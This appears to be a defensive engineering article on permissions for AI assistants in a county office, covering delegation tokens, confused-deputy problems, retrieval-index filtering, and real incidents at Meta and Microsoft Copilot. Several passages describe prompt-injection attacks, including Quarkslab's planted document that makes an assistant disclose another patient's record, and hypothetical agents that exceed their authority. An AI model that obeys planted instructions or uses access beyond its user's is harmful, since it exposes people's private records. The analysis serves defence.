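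*Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026), an engineering article from the consultancy Sakura Sky, describes a design that sets the agent's authority separately for each connected system. The agent makes one query with a token on the employee's behalf. It uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. A separate program waits for approval before sending email for the agent. An office that copied this design would still need to decide what the agent may return to each employee from systems it accesses under its own identity.

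A fixed report can still disclose too much if it covers very few people. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge whether a user may see information an agent has combined from several sources. A later section covers this question.

### Whether the tool should receive all of the user's access

Supporters of delegation agree that the assistant shouldn't exceed its user's permissions, but they disagree about whether it should have all of them. In the rule, full inheritance means that T and S are so wide that E = U.

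Full inheritance is the simpler arrangement. Idaho's technology office and NHS England describe Microsoft's Copilot as working this way, drawing on whatever the user is allowed to open. The clerk could already read all 4,000 files, so the assistant discloses nothing to the clerk that is off limits. The office also maintains one set of permissions instead of two.

A stronger argument is that nobody can predict which files will be needed to answer a question. Suppose the clerk asks whether the office has dealt with damp like Mill Court's before. The best match may be in any of the 3,900 intake forms, including the 800 that the assistant can't read. If its scope were set to one case, the assistant would find nothing and might report that there was no precedent. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions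 "might not be fully predictable". Repeatedly asking the user to approve more access is a poor solution, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them (see the section on logging and testing).

One argument for giving the tool less access than the staff member is that it uses access very differently. A clerk who can open 4,000 files might open 20 in a day, while an assistant with the same access can search all of them to answer one question. In the NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents work far faster and at a far larger scale than people and can pursue a goal in unexpected ways. An agent with broad access might use data or tools nobody meant it to use, or even delete an entire dataset. Planted instructions add to the risk because the person who wrote them may have no permissions at the office.

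Narrow permissions don't remove the danger. Fisher and Galluzzo write that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still gain more access by exploiting a software weakness or finding a forgotten password. A reader commenting on the post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with it. This is true of the Mill Court request, where the assistant could still misreport any of the 40 forms. That is a reason to add other controls while keeping permissions narrow, since a mistake involving 40 files is usually easier to correct than one involving 4,000.

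SpruceID, the blog of Spruce Systems, suggests giving an agent narrow access at first and widening it on request. An agent that needs more access would send a request to a human approver or another authorised agent, written so that the approver can understand it without having followed the task. This suits rare and serious requests, such as opening a sealed complaint. If another agent does the approving, though, the office still has to decide what that agent may approve.

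If the language model chooses the scope, a planted instruction can make it request a wider one. If the clerk has to choose it every time, they will probably learn to pick the widest option. In the Mill Court example, ordinary software can take the scope from the case open on the clerk's screen. The model then doesn't have to judge the scope and the clerk has no extra work, but this works only when the question belongs to a case.

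Neither side has much measured evidence. Fisher and Galluzzo based their post on public comments and discussions with people in the field, and it includes no experiment comparing full with reduced access. Still, the two limits have different drawbacks, which suggests treating them separately. T takes the office some work but rarely hinders a clerk, so the office could always use it to keep out personnel records, sealed complaints and permission to edit. S can spoil an answer if it is too narrow, so the office could set it to the open case by default and let the clerk choose a wider search, up to the 3,200 shared files, when looking for a precedent.

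### What newer standards add

The county's token describes its scope in a few words, and traditional OAuth scopes, such as "read files", are often even coarser. Rich Authorization Requests, a standard published in 2023, lets a program send a structured description instead. The assistant could specify the action (read), the type of file (intake form) and the case (Mill Court) in separate fields that the file store can check. The NIST post presents the standard as a response to concerns about scopes that are too coarse and never change.

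Transaction Tokens deal with longer chains. The assistant might call a search service, which calls the file store, which calls a program that reads scanned pages. At each step, the system could lose track of the clerk or a program could gain extra permissions. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of the original authorization along the whole chain, so that each program could receive less authority than the one before it but not more. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, ways to do this in the specification were still being explored in August 2026.

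The identity assertion grant is for files in another organisation's system, such as a case management service that the county rents from a software company. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how an application can use proof of the user's sign-in to get a token for the other service. The request goes through the identity provider that the service already trusts for single sign-on, so the county could control the connection centrally. The method is also known as Cross-App Access and builds on token exchange. The version of 21 May 2026 was a working group draft, not yet a standard.

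The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI assistants to tools and data. According to Booth and colleagues, it authorizes agents mainly through OAuth and follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in February 2026. MCP has no separate permission system for government files, so an office that connects its files through it has the same decisions to make about U, T and S.

MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information partway through a task, a feature called elicitation. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that a tool could use it to ask for a password, which would turn delegation back into impersonation. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

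Software makers also need to agree on how a token should identify the tool. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that systems represent delegation inconsistently and have to rely on their own conventions. One company's authorization server might therefore issue a token with two names, and another company's file store might read only one of them. McGuinness proposes a common format in which "sub" always identifies the person who gave the authority and "act.sub" the program using it, as in the clerk's token above. The proposal was an individual's draft, dated 30 April 2026 and due to expire on 1 November unless he renewed it.

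In a March filing to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a wider mismatch, in which people and agents expect detailed access decisions from identity systems that are still maturing. An office can still build the Mill Court example now, because OAuth 2.0, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are published standards. Fisher and Galluzzo also write that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrow tokens for a single system.

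### NIST's project and the gap in its scope

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agent identity and authorization. One possible use was an agent that helps staff with everyday tasks, such as managing calendars and working on policy documents, and needs delegated access to several data sources. The public could comment until 2 April.

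The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, scheduled for 10 November. The announcement still described the project as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" for "super intelligence" where the paper had "AI". It links to a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis, but NCCoE has not yet published a draft project description. NIST staff have continued the series of posts that Fisher and Galluzzo began in August, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October. Government offices therefore have advice from NIST on delegation but no tested example to copy.

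Even a finished example might not cover the county's assistant, because the concept paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages that a search has retrieved. The project would cover agents that choose what to retrieve, but not a simpler assistant that searches an index once for each question. Many offices will want that simpler assistant for questions like the clerk's about Mill Court.

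An assistant that answers from a search index needs an extra check. The index holds copies of passages from the files, so the assistant can answer a clerk without sending the file store a request. Unless the index applies the clerk's and the assistant's permissions itself, nothing checks the token, however carefully the authorization server wrote it.

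## Tools that can reach more than the person using them

When nothing checks the clerk's permissions, the assistant can tell the clerk anything its own permissions allow it to read. Those permissions are often much wider than the clerk's, because the same assistant has to work for everyone in the office. Such a program can do harm even if its code has no faults, as the computer company Tymshare discovered in the 1970s.

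### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the software architect Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Hardy changed only inessential details.

Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the computer. They could also name a file for its debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes. The compiler also saved statistics on how people used the programming language in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

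Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, and the compiler could write anywhere in SYSX. The compiler overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

Hardy could not find a line of code to blame, because the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. If the compiler had refused all files in SYSX, it would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it had refused only the billing file, someone would have had to update it for every other sensitive file. The last version Hardy wrote of the rules for opening a file had fourteen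 "and"s and "or"s.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command that let programs choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give programs capabilities, each of which identifies a file and grants the right to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the customer didn't have.

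The clerk's access token does a similar job, because it is sent with the request and identifies whose authority the assistant is using. But if the assistant also has a service account, it has the same problem as the compiler. Its developers must make sure it uses the clerk's token for every file it opens for the clerk, because a single mistake can let it open a file with the service account's wider access.

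### An ordinary question about 14 Alder Street

Suppose the county's assistant has a service account that can read every file, including the sealed complaint about 14 Alder Street. The building's landlord calls to ask why the county inspected it in March. The intake form shows that an inspection took place but doesn't give the reason, so the clerk asks the assistant. It searches every file, finds the sealed complaint as the best match, and answers that the landlord was reported for broken heating, naming the tenant who reported him. The clerk reads this answer to the landlord.

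The office has broken its promise to the informant, even though nobody attacked the system, the clerk was trying to help a caller, and the assistant's answer was accurate. The customer at Tymshare had to know the name of the billing file, whereas the clerk did not even know that the sealed complaint existed.

### How a tool ends up with too much access

A single account shared by all users is the easiest to set up, but it needs permission to read every file that any of them might need. An account that serves only the clerk and the inspector has to cover 5,400 files, which is the clerk's 4,000 plus the inspector's 2,500, minus the 1,100 they have in common. The clerk gains access to 1,400 inspection reports, and the inspector gains access to 2,900 intake forms. If the payroll officer starts using the assistant too, the account also needs 600 personnel records, and the clerk and the inspector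 can then get those as well, even though their roles haven't changed.

Cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned about such accounts in May 2026. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

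Some agents run with the permissions of whoever built them. Suppose the county's investigator, who may read sealed complaints, builds an agent that summarises open cases and shares it with the inspectors. If the agent signs in as the investigator, an inspector who asks about 14 Alder Street can learn the informant's name. The agent's access also changes with the investigator's job, so a promotion could widen what every inspector can read through it, even if nobody changes the agent.

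This matters more now that staff can build agents without knowing how to program. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) offered all 3 million of its personnel a tool for building them. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* promotes sharing agents with teams "for immediate deployment" but does not explain whether a shared agent uses the permissions of its author or of the person running it.

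Permissions can also go out of date while an agent is running. Some software checks them when the agent starts and does not check again until the agent is restarted. The employee who works as a clerk on Mondays and a payroll officer on Fridays might start an agent on Friday and leave it running over the weekend. On Monday the agent could still read 600 personnel records, although the employee has signed in only as a clerk.

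The Five Eyes agencies describe how an attacker could exploit this. In their example, an organisation adds another company's scheduling software to a customer support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the software can use account functions that should require a new check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend using one central service to check identity and permissions at every request.

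When agents pass requests to one another, the system can lose the record of which user made the original request. Suppose the clerk's assistant asks a scheduling agent when the inspector will visit Mill Court, and the scheduling agent asks a case agent what the visit is about. If each agent checks only that the request came from another county agent, the case agent receives nothing that identifies the clerk. It may answer from every file it can read, and the other two agents will pass that answer back to the clerk. The clerk could then see too much even if each agent had sensible permissions for its own job.

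The agencies also warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who controls the second can influence the first. They recommend keeping a register of approved agents, refusing requests from any agent not on it, and recording who delegated what to whom and when each delegation expires. The register alone is not enough for the clerk's question, because all three agents would be on it, so the request also has to carry the clerk's identity from one agent to the next.

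### The Five Eyes advice and what governments do

The guidance combines several of these problems in a procurement scenario. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool connected to the procurement agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent's actions (a later section covers misleading logs).

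An insider can do something similar with a single request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the system checks the agent's permissions but not who made the request.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed before automating it. Taken literally, the limit on tasks would rule out most of what the county wants from its assistant. Intake forms contain tenants' names, addresses and complaints, so the clerk's assistant could read only the 100 office procedures.

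Governments already use agents for more than non-sensitive tasks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that Pentagon staff had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after Agent Designer became available, and had used them about 1.1 million times. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported that these agents work at Impact Level 5, a security level for sensitive but unclassified data. In its announcement, the department suggested using agents to turn images containing controlled unclassified information, which agencies have to protect, into memos. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to stick to non-sensitive tasks, which the department's own National Security Agency helped issue.

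A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the platform's authorisation shows it meets rigorous security controls and that the department sets clear operational boundaries. Andrew Mapes, a senior AI official there, argued that moving slowly is also dangerous because adversaries could get ahead. The authorisation is evidence about the platform, but it does not by itself show that each of 103,000 agents stays within the permissions of whoever is using it.

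For serious actions, the Five Eyes agencies stress human approval more than any other safeguard, and that approval needs staff. Nearly 200 agents already run autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A Pentagon official presented the department's AI platform as help for a workforce that had lost "really, really good people" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Staff shortages give agencies a reason to use agents but leave fewer people to supervise them.

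It is hard to tell how much harm this gap between advice and practice causes. The agencies describe hypothetical scenarios and give no figures on how often agents exceed their users' permissions. The Pentagon's figures count agents and sessions, not the files agents opened. Many of the popular agents only draft documents for a person to review, which is less risky than approving payments.

The guidance also recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access in stages. It is mainly about systems that act without continuous human involvement, so it applies less directly to an assistant that only reads files and answers questions. The county could begin with its office procedures and add intake forms once it has confirmed that the assistant stays within the clerk's permissions. It could block the assistant's access to sealed complaints and personnel records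 throughout.

### Missing checks at Meta and in the US Army

The best-documented recent failure of this kind happened at Meta, which introduced an AI support assistant in March 2026 to help people recover their Instagram accounts. Someone who was locked out could ask for a password reset link. The system should have sent the link only to the email address on the account, but it did not check that the requester's address matched it. Strangers could therefore receive the link and take over any account without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

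The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered on 31 May. The number is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages to the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

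Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter of 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026), that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code was to blame. Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links, and promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back. A spokesperson soon said the problem was fixed. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

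This is the same problem as the compiler and the billing file. The support system had authority to send a reset link for any account, and people used it to take accounts they had no authority over. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) said the attack hardly needed trickery, because Meta had given the chatbot the power to rush through the whole recovery process. Even if Meta is right that the assistant itself worked properly, users still had their accounts taken. An office that tests only how its assistant answers questions could miss the same kind of bug in the systems behind it.

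The US Army found a more basic gap in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. NGC2 is a data platform, not an AI assistant, and connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025. Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did.

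Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing security problems. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the system's common data layer as it moved beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense (2026). An Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that by August every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the system. Those reviews address the memo's complaint about unsafe software more directly than its complaint about who could see what.

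The memo matters for AI assistants because an assistant that inherits its user's permissions can read whatever the platform lets that user read. If the platform lets every user read everything, the assistant can too. An office with such a platform has to fix the platform's permissions before it connects an assistant.

### Where the check belongs

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show where the access check should go. Patients could sign in and ask about their records. To answer, the language model gave a patient number to a tool, a short program that fetches a patient's history from the database. The tool returned that patient's record without checking who had signed in.

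Quarkslab signed in as patient 1 and asked the assistant for another patient's history, which it supplied. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's instructions limiting it to the signed-in patient's records, and the assistant refused the same request. But when Quarkslab gave it a document containing an instruction to fetch patient 2's history, the assistant complied.

For the last test, Quarkslab went back to the original instructions and changed the tool to compare the patient number with the signed-in user's identity, and the document no longer worked.

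| Instructions to the model | Check in the tool | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | patient 1 asks for another record | disclosed |
| "Only the signed-in patient" | none | patient 1 asks for another record | refused |
| "Only the signed-in patient" | none | a document asks for patient 2's record | disclosed |
| General | compares patient with sign-in | a document asks for patient 2's record | refused |

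This demonstration used a home-made application and a model from early 2024, and Quarkslab does not report how often each attempt succeeded. A newer model might well ignore the document. But the result in the last row does not depend on the model, because the tool refuses the request even if the model makes it.

Quarkslab also shows a simpler fix, in which the model supplies no patient number and the tool always fetches the record of whoever has signed in. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, since the model can no longer name a file the user has no right to. It suits patients, who each need one record. The county's clerk needs thousands of files, so the model has to be able to name the one to fetch. The tool must then check that file against the clerk's permissions, taking the clerk's identity from the sign-in and never from text the model has written.

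### When a document misleads the assistant

The document in Quarkslab's test is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a file or message as an instruction. This creates a second kind of confused deputy, in which the assistant gives its authority to whoever wrote the document, rather than to a clerk who lacks that authority, as happens with a shared account. The writer may not work for the office or have an account there. This can happen even when all of the assistant's authority comes from the clerk, so delegation does not remove the problem.

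Outsiders can easily get instructions to a county office's AI assistant because the office invites the public to send complaints, letters and attachments, all of which go into the files the assistant reads. A landlord could put an instruction in a complaint, and the assistant would read it when a clerk made a routine request for a summary.

Researchers have twice shown that outsiders could have used Microsoft 365 Copilot against its own users. Aim Security, a start-up, found the first flaw in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an outsider could have obtained sensitive information from an employee's files and messages without the employee clicking on anything. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the exposed data could have included everything Copilot had access to, such as chat histories,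 stored documents and Teams conversations. Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

Varonis, another security company, disclosed the second flaw, SearchLeak, in June 2026. McCann's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (2026) reported that one click by an employee could have exposed emails, documents, meeting notes and sign-in codes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 on the industry's ten-point severity scale. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers and that Varonis had presented a demonstration, not an attack seen in use.

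Both flaws have been fixed, and neither is known to have harmed a customer, but the underlying weakness remains. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and compared them to a person who does everything they read. McCann makes the same point about SearchLeak and expects researchers to find new ways to exploit the weakness. An office that uses such an assistant should therefore plan for it to occasionally follow an instruction in a document it reads.

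### How inherited permissions limit the damage

In both cases, Copilot's permissions would have limited an attacker to what the targeted employee could open. But an employee's own data can include sensitive content, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* pointed out about EchoLeak.

In the county office, an instruction that takes over an assistant with the shared service account could reach all 100,000 files. If the assistant inherits the clerk's permissions, the instruction could reach only 4,000, and the sealed complaint would not be among them. However, the landlord who wrote the instruction has no right to read any of those 4,000 files. Inherited permissions limit the assistant to files the clerk can read, but they do not ensure that only the clerk receives the information.

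The limit also depends on whom the attacker targets. An instruction that reaches the investigator's assistant could expose sealed complaints, so a determined attacker would target the investigator. The limit is also too wide if the clerk's own access is too wide. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, recommended that administrators reassess permissions to reduce the impact of similar flaws.

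Narrower task scopes reduce the number further. Under the intersection rule, an assistant working on the Mill Court case for the clerk can read only 40 intake forms. The Five Eyes agencies recommend limiting an agent to the exact resources, operations and time that a task needs, and removing any extra access as soon as the task ends. An assistant limited this way could not open the file of a tenant in another building, even if a hidden instruction in a Mill Court complaint told it to.

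Task scopes work less well against people involved in the case. The Mill Court landlord may only want to know which of the building's tenants complained. If the landlord submits a false complaint containing a hidden instruction, it becomes one of the 40 forms. Even the smallest useful scope would include the other 39, which are the ones the landlord wants to see.

The office can also restrict where the assistant sends information. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as another instance of a pattern already seen in a dozen products. The county's assistant needs private data to do its job, and the county cannot keep out malicious text because it has to accept complaints from the public. The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to remove,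 because an assistant that answers the clerk's questions has little need to contact outside websites or send email by itself.

If the office wants the assistant to send email, the clerk could approve each message after seeing the full text and the recipient's address. The Five Eyes agencies include sending data out of the network among the actions that may need human approval, and they want system designers, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also recommend separating agents that read from agents that act. One county agent could read complaints but not send anything, while another sends appointment letters and can see only the date, the address and the recipient. The second agent must not accept free text from the first, because that text could carry a hidden instruction.

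Limits on outgoing data can fail too. Microsoft had restricted which outside sites Copilot could contact, but McCann reports that Varonis found a way around the limits. Such limits also get in the way of ordinary work, for example when an inspector wants the assistant to look up a building code on a state website. The office could allow a short list of sites, but someone would have to check each one because data could leave through it.

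None of these limits would have protected the informant at 14 Alder Street. The assistant sent its answer to the clerk, who was the right person to receive an answer, and the clerk repeated it over the telephone. To protect the informant, the office has to keep the text of the sealed complaint out of the model's input when the clerk asks a question.

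## Filtering files before the model sees them

The assistant gets its text from a search index, so the office can protect the informant by controlling what the index returns. Checking the finished answer works less well. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that stops a model from copying its sources word for word. Copying of 20-token runs (tokens are words or parts of words) fell to zero, but an attacker who adapted the questions as they went still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with three questions.

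### The index as a second copy of the records

Whoever builds the index must choose a passage length. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that passages that are too long obscure the main point, while passages that are too short lose their meaning. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) used passages of 300 tokens, each overlapping the previous one by 50. At those settings, a sealed complaint of 800 tokens becomes three passages, covering tokens 1–300, 251–550 and 501–800.

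An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Thornton's main test used 384 numbers per vector. When the clerk asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector q, and the search looks for passages whose vectors p point in a similar direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

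The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a question about mould might be (3, 1), a passage about damp walls (2, 1) and a payroll record (1, 4). The damp passage scores 7 / (3.16 × 2.24) = 0.99 and the payroll record scores 7 / (3.16 × 4.12) = 0.54, so the damp passage ranks higher.

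Comparing the question with every passage is slow in a large index. Many indexes therefore link each passage's vector to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links until it stops finding closer passages. This is much faster but can miss some matches.

At two passages per file, the county's index would hold 200,000 passages. Indexes often store the text of each passage beside its vector, where the file store's access lists don't apply, so *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) treats the index as another target for attackers. It cites a warning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, that an index shared by several groups of users can leak information between them if its access controls are inadequate.

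Storing only the vectors doesn't remove the risk, because an attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct the text. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which reconstructions from unprotected vectors scored 83 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the original wording. Encrypting the vectors reduced the score to 12. But in a test on clinical notes, a standard reconstruction tool recovered almost nothing because it handled medical language poorly.

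Some indexes only mark a vector as deleted and keep it until somebody rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues report that attackers can still turn such vectors back into text. The county should therefore protect the index files and their backups as strictly as the most sensitive record in them, or leave sealed complaints out of the index.

### Four ways to apply permissions

An office can apply the clerk's permissions to an index in four main ways:

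| Design | What the search covers for the clerk | How current the permissions are | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | passages from 4,000 files | as of the last synchronisation | every passage needs a correct access list |
| Filter after the search | passages from all 100,000 files | as of the last synchronisation | most results may be unreadable |
| Live check with the file store | depends on the filter used with it | current | one extra request per file found |
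| Separate index for each role | passages from 4,000 files | as of the last rebuild | shared files take up space several times |

To filter before the search, the indexing program copies each file's access list into every passage from that file. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an engineering account from April, describes such a system. A customer wanted briefings for several groups of staff, based on a large number of documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, many of them highly sensitive. The engineers' program read each document's permissions, including those inherited from folders, and stored the permitted users and groups with the text. It identified people by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses change.

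For the county, the search could work like this:

```
find_passages(question, clerk, assistant):
    groups = the groups the clerk belongs to now
    readable = every passage where
        (clerk is in passage.allowed_users
         or any of groups is in passage.allowed_groups)
        and passage.file_class is in assistant.approved_classes
    return the 20 passages in readable closest to question
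```

The search leaves out any passage without an access list, which is safer if the indexing program makes a mistake. The line about approved classes applies the assistant's own limits as well as the clerk's. For simplicity, the calculations below use only the clerk's 4,000 files.

The indexing program needs wide access, which Microsoft's engineers also limited. They gave it a permission that covers no SharePoint site until an administrator adds one. They warn against the alternative, which would let it read every site in the organisation.

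Filtering after the search is easier to build. The index returns the best matches from all 100,000 files, and the assistant's software removes those the clerk may not read, then passes the rest to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the weakest design, because unauthorised text has already left the index and only one filter keeps it from reaching the model. Microsoft's engineers also consider it a mistake.

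In a live check, the assistant queries the file store to see whether the clerk may open each file now. This doesn't depend on an old copy of the access list, but it is slow if the assistant has to check hundreds of files for every question. If a filter runs before the search, the assistant only has to check the passages the search returns, which takes at most 20 requests for 20 passages.

With separate indexes, each role has one containing only the files that role may read. The tool never searches the clerk's index to answer an inspector's question, so a faulty filter can't expose files from it. For a person with two roles, the tool must either search both indexes or use another that combines them.

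These designs can be combined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an official who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The system it describes filters files both before and after the search, and keeps the most restricted ones in a separate store. The county could likewise put sealed complaints in an index that only the investigator's assistant can search.

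Researchers have also tried building permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform vectors differently for each access policy, so that a question matches only passages under the same policy. This reduces the need for a filter during the search, but the office still has to assign the right policy to each passage.

### The cost of filtering afterwards

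The clerk is allowed to read 4% of the county's files. If the files are of similar length and the matches for a question are spread evenly among them, the top 20 results contain an average of 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 passages the clerk is allowed to read. The chance that they contain none is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. In those cases the assistant would have no text to give the model, even if the files the clerk is allowed to read contained a good answer.

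The software can compensate by fetching more results. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how much wider the search has to be with an inflation factor:

λ = items in the index / items in the index that the role may read

For the clerk, λ = 100,000 / 4,000 = 25, so the software has to fetch 500 results to get an average of 20 readable ones. For an inspector limited to the 580 files needed for one district, λ is 173 after rounding up, so the software has to fetch 3,460. Han and colleagues found that search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates the search examines.

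Permissions tend to follow subject matter, so the share of matching files that a clerk may read depends on the question. Of the 46 files in the Mill Court case, 40 are intake forms that the clerk may read, so a random selection of 20 would include about 17 readable files. But if the clerk asks what inspectors found behind the walls there, the closest matches will probably be inspection reports, and the filter may remove all of them. The intake forms that mention damp could be much further down the list.

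Han and colleagues measured this effect on a million image vectors, with access rules adapted from a benchmark of organisational roles. They compared questions that resembled a role's own files with questions that didn't. Recall was the share of the ten closest permitted items that the search found. Searching a shared index and filtering the results afterwards gave a recall of only 0.90 to 0.93 for questions that didn't resemble the role's files, even with the wider search. Using a separate index for each role kept recall at 0.99 or above.

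Filtering during the search can be even worse if the index relies on links between neighbouring passages, because the path from one permitted passage to another may run through passages the user can't read. In the same test, ACORN-1, a method that filters as it follows the links, found fewer than 40% of the items it should have. A version with more links found 94% to 97%.

A filter can also improve the results, because passages the staff member isn't allowed to read take up space. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports tests on an assistant's stored memories. Without access limits, forbidden items reached the model's input in 82% of 100,000 trials. Filtering before or after the search kept all of them out, and both methods found considerably more of the permitted evidence than searching without limits. Filtering afterwards never ran out of results, because each test included only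 eight distracting items and the filter examined 20 results. It could run out for the county's clerk, because 96,000 files the clerk isn't allowed to read could take up those 20 places.

### The storage cost of separate indexes

Separate indexes avoid these problems but store shared files more than once. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) found that one index per role could take seven times the memory of a single shared index. Han and colleagues measured ratios of 5.3 to 15.1 across three datasets.

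Both teams propose a compromise in which roles with similar permissions share an index and only some files are duplicated. Zhong and colleagues' system answered up to 13.5 times faster than searching a shared index and filtering the results afterwards, and it used 1.24 times the memory. In a test where the average user could read 3.6% of the documents, close to the clerk's 4%, it was about six times faster and used 1.4 times the storage. When users could read 28.5% on average, even a full index for each role was hardly faster than filtering afterwards.

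In Han and colleagues' tests, their method, VEDA, was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than Zhong and colleagues', with a storage target of 1.1 times that of a single index. Each team tested its own method, and both used generated access rules rather than an organisation's real ones. Both teams found that filtering after the search is least efficient when people can read only a small part of the collection, which is normal in an office that applies least privilege.

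These speeds matter more to a national agency than to the county. The clerk's and inspector's roles cover 5,400 different files, and separate indexes would store 6,500, only 1.2 times as many. Han and colleagues also found that for fewer than about 3,000 vectors, comparing the question with every vector is faster than following links. An inspector's 580 files would produce about 1,160 passages, so the software could filter first and then check every remaining passage. The county therefore has little reason to filter only after the search.

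### Permissions that are out of date

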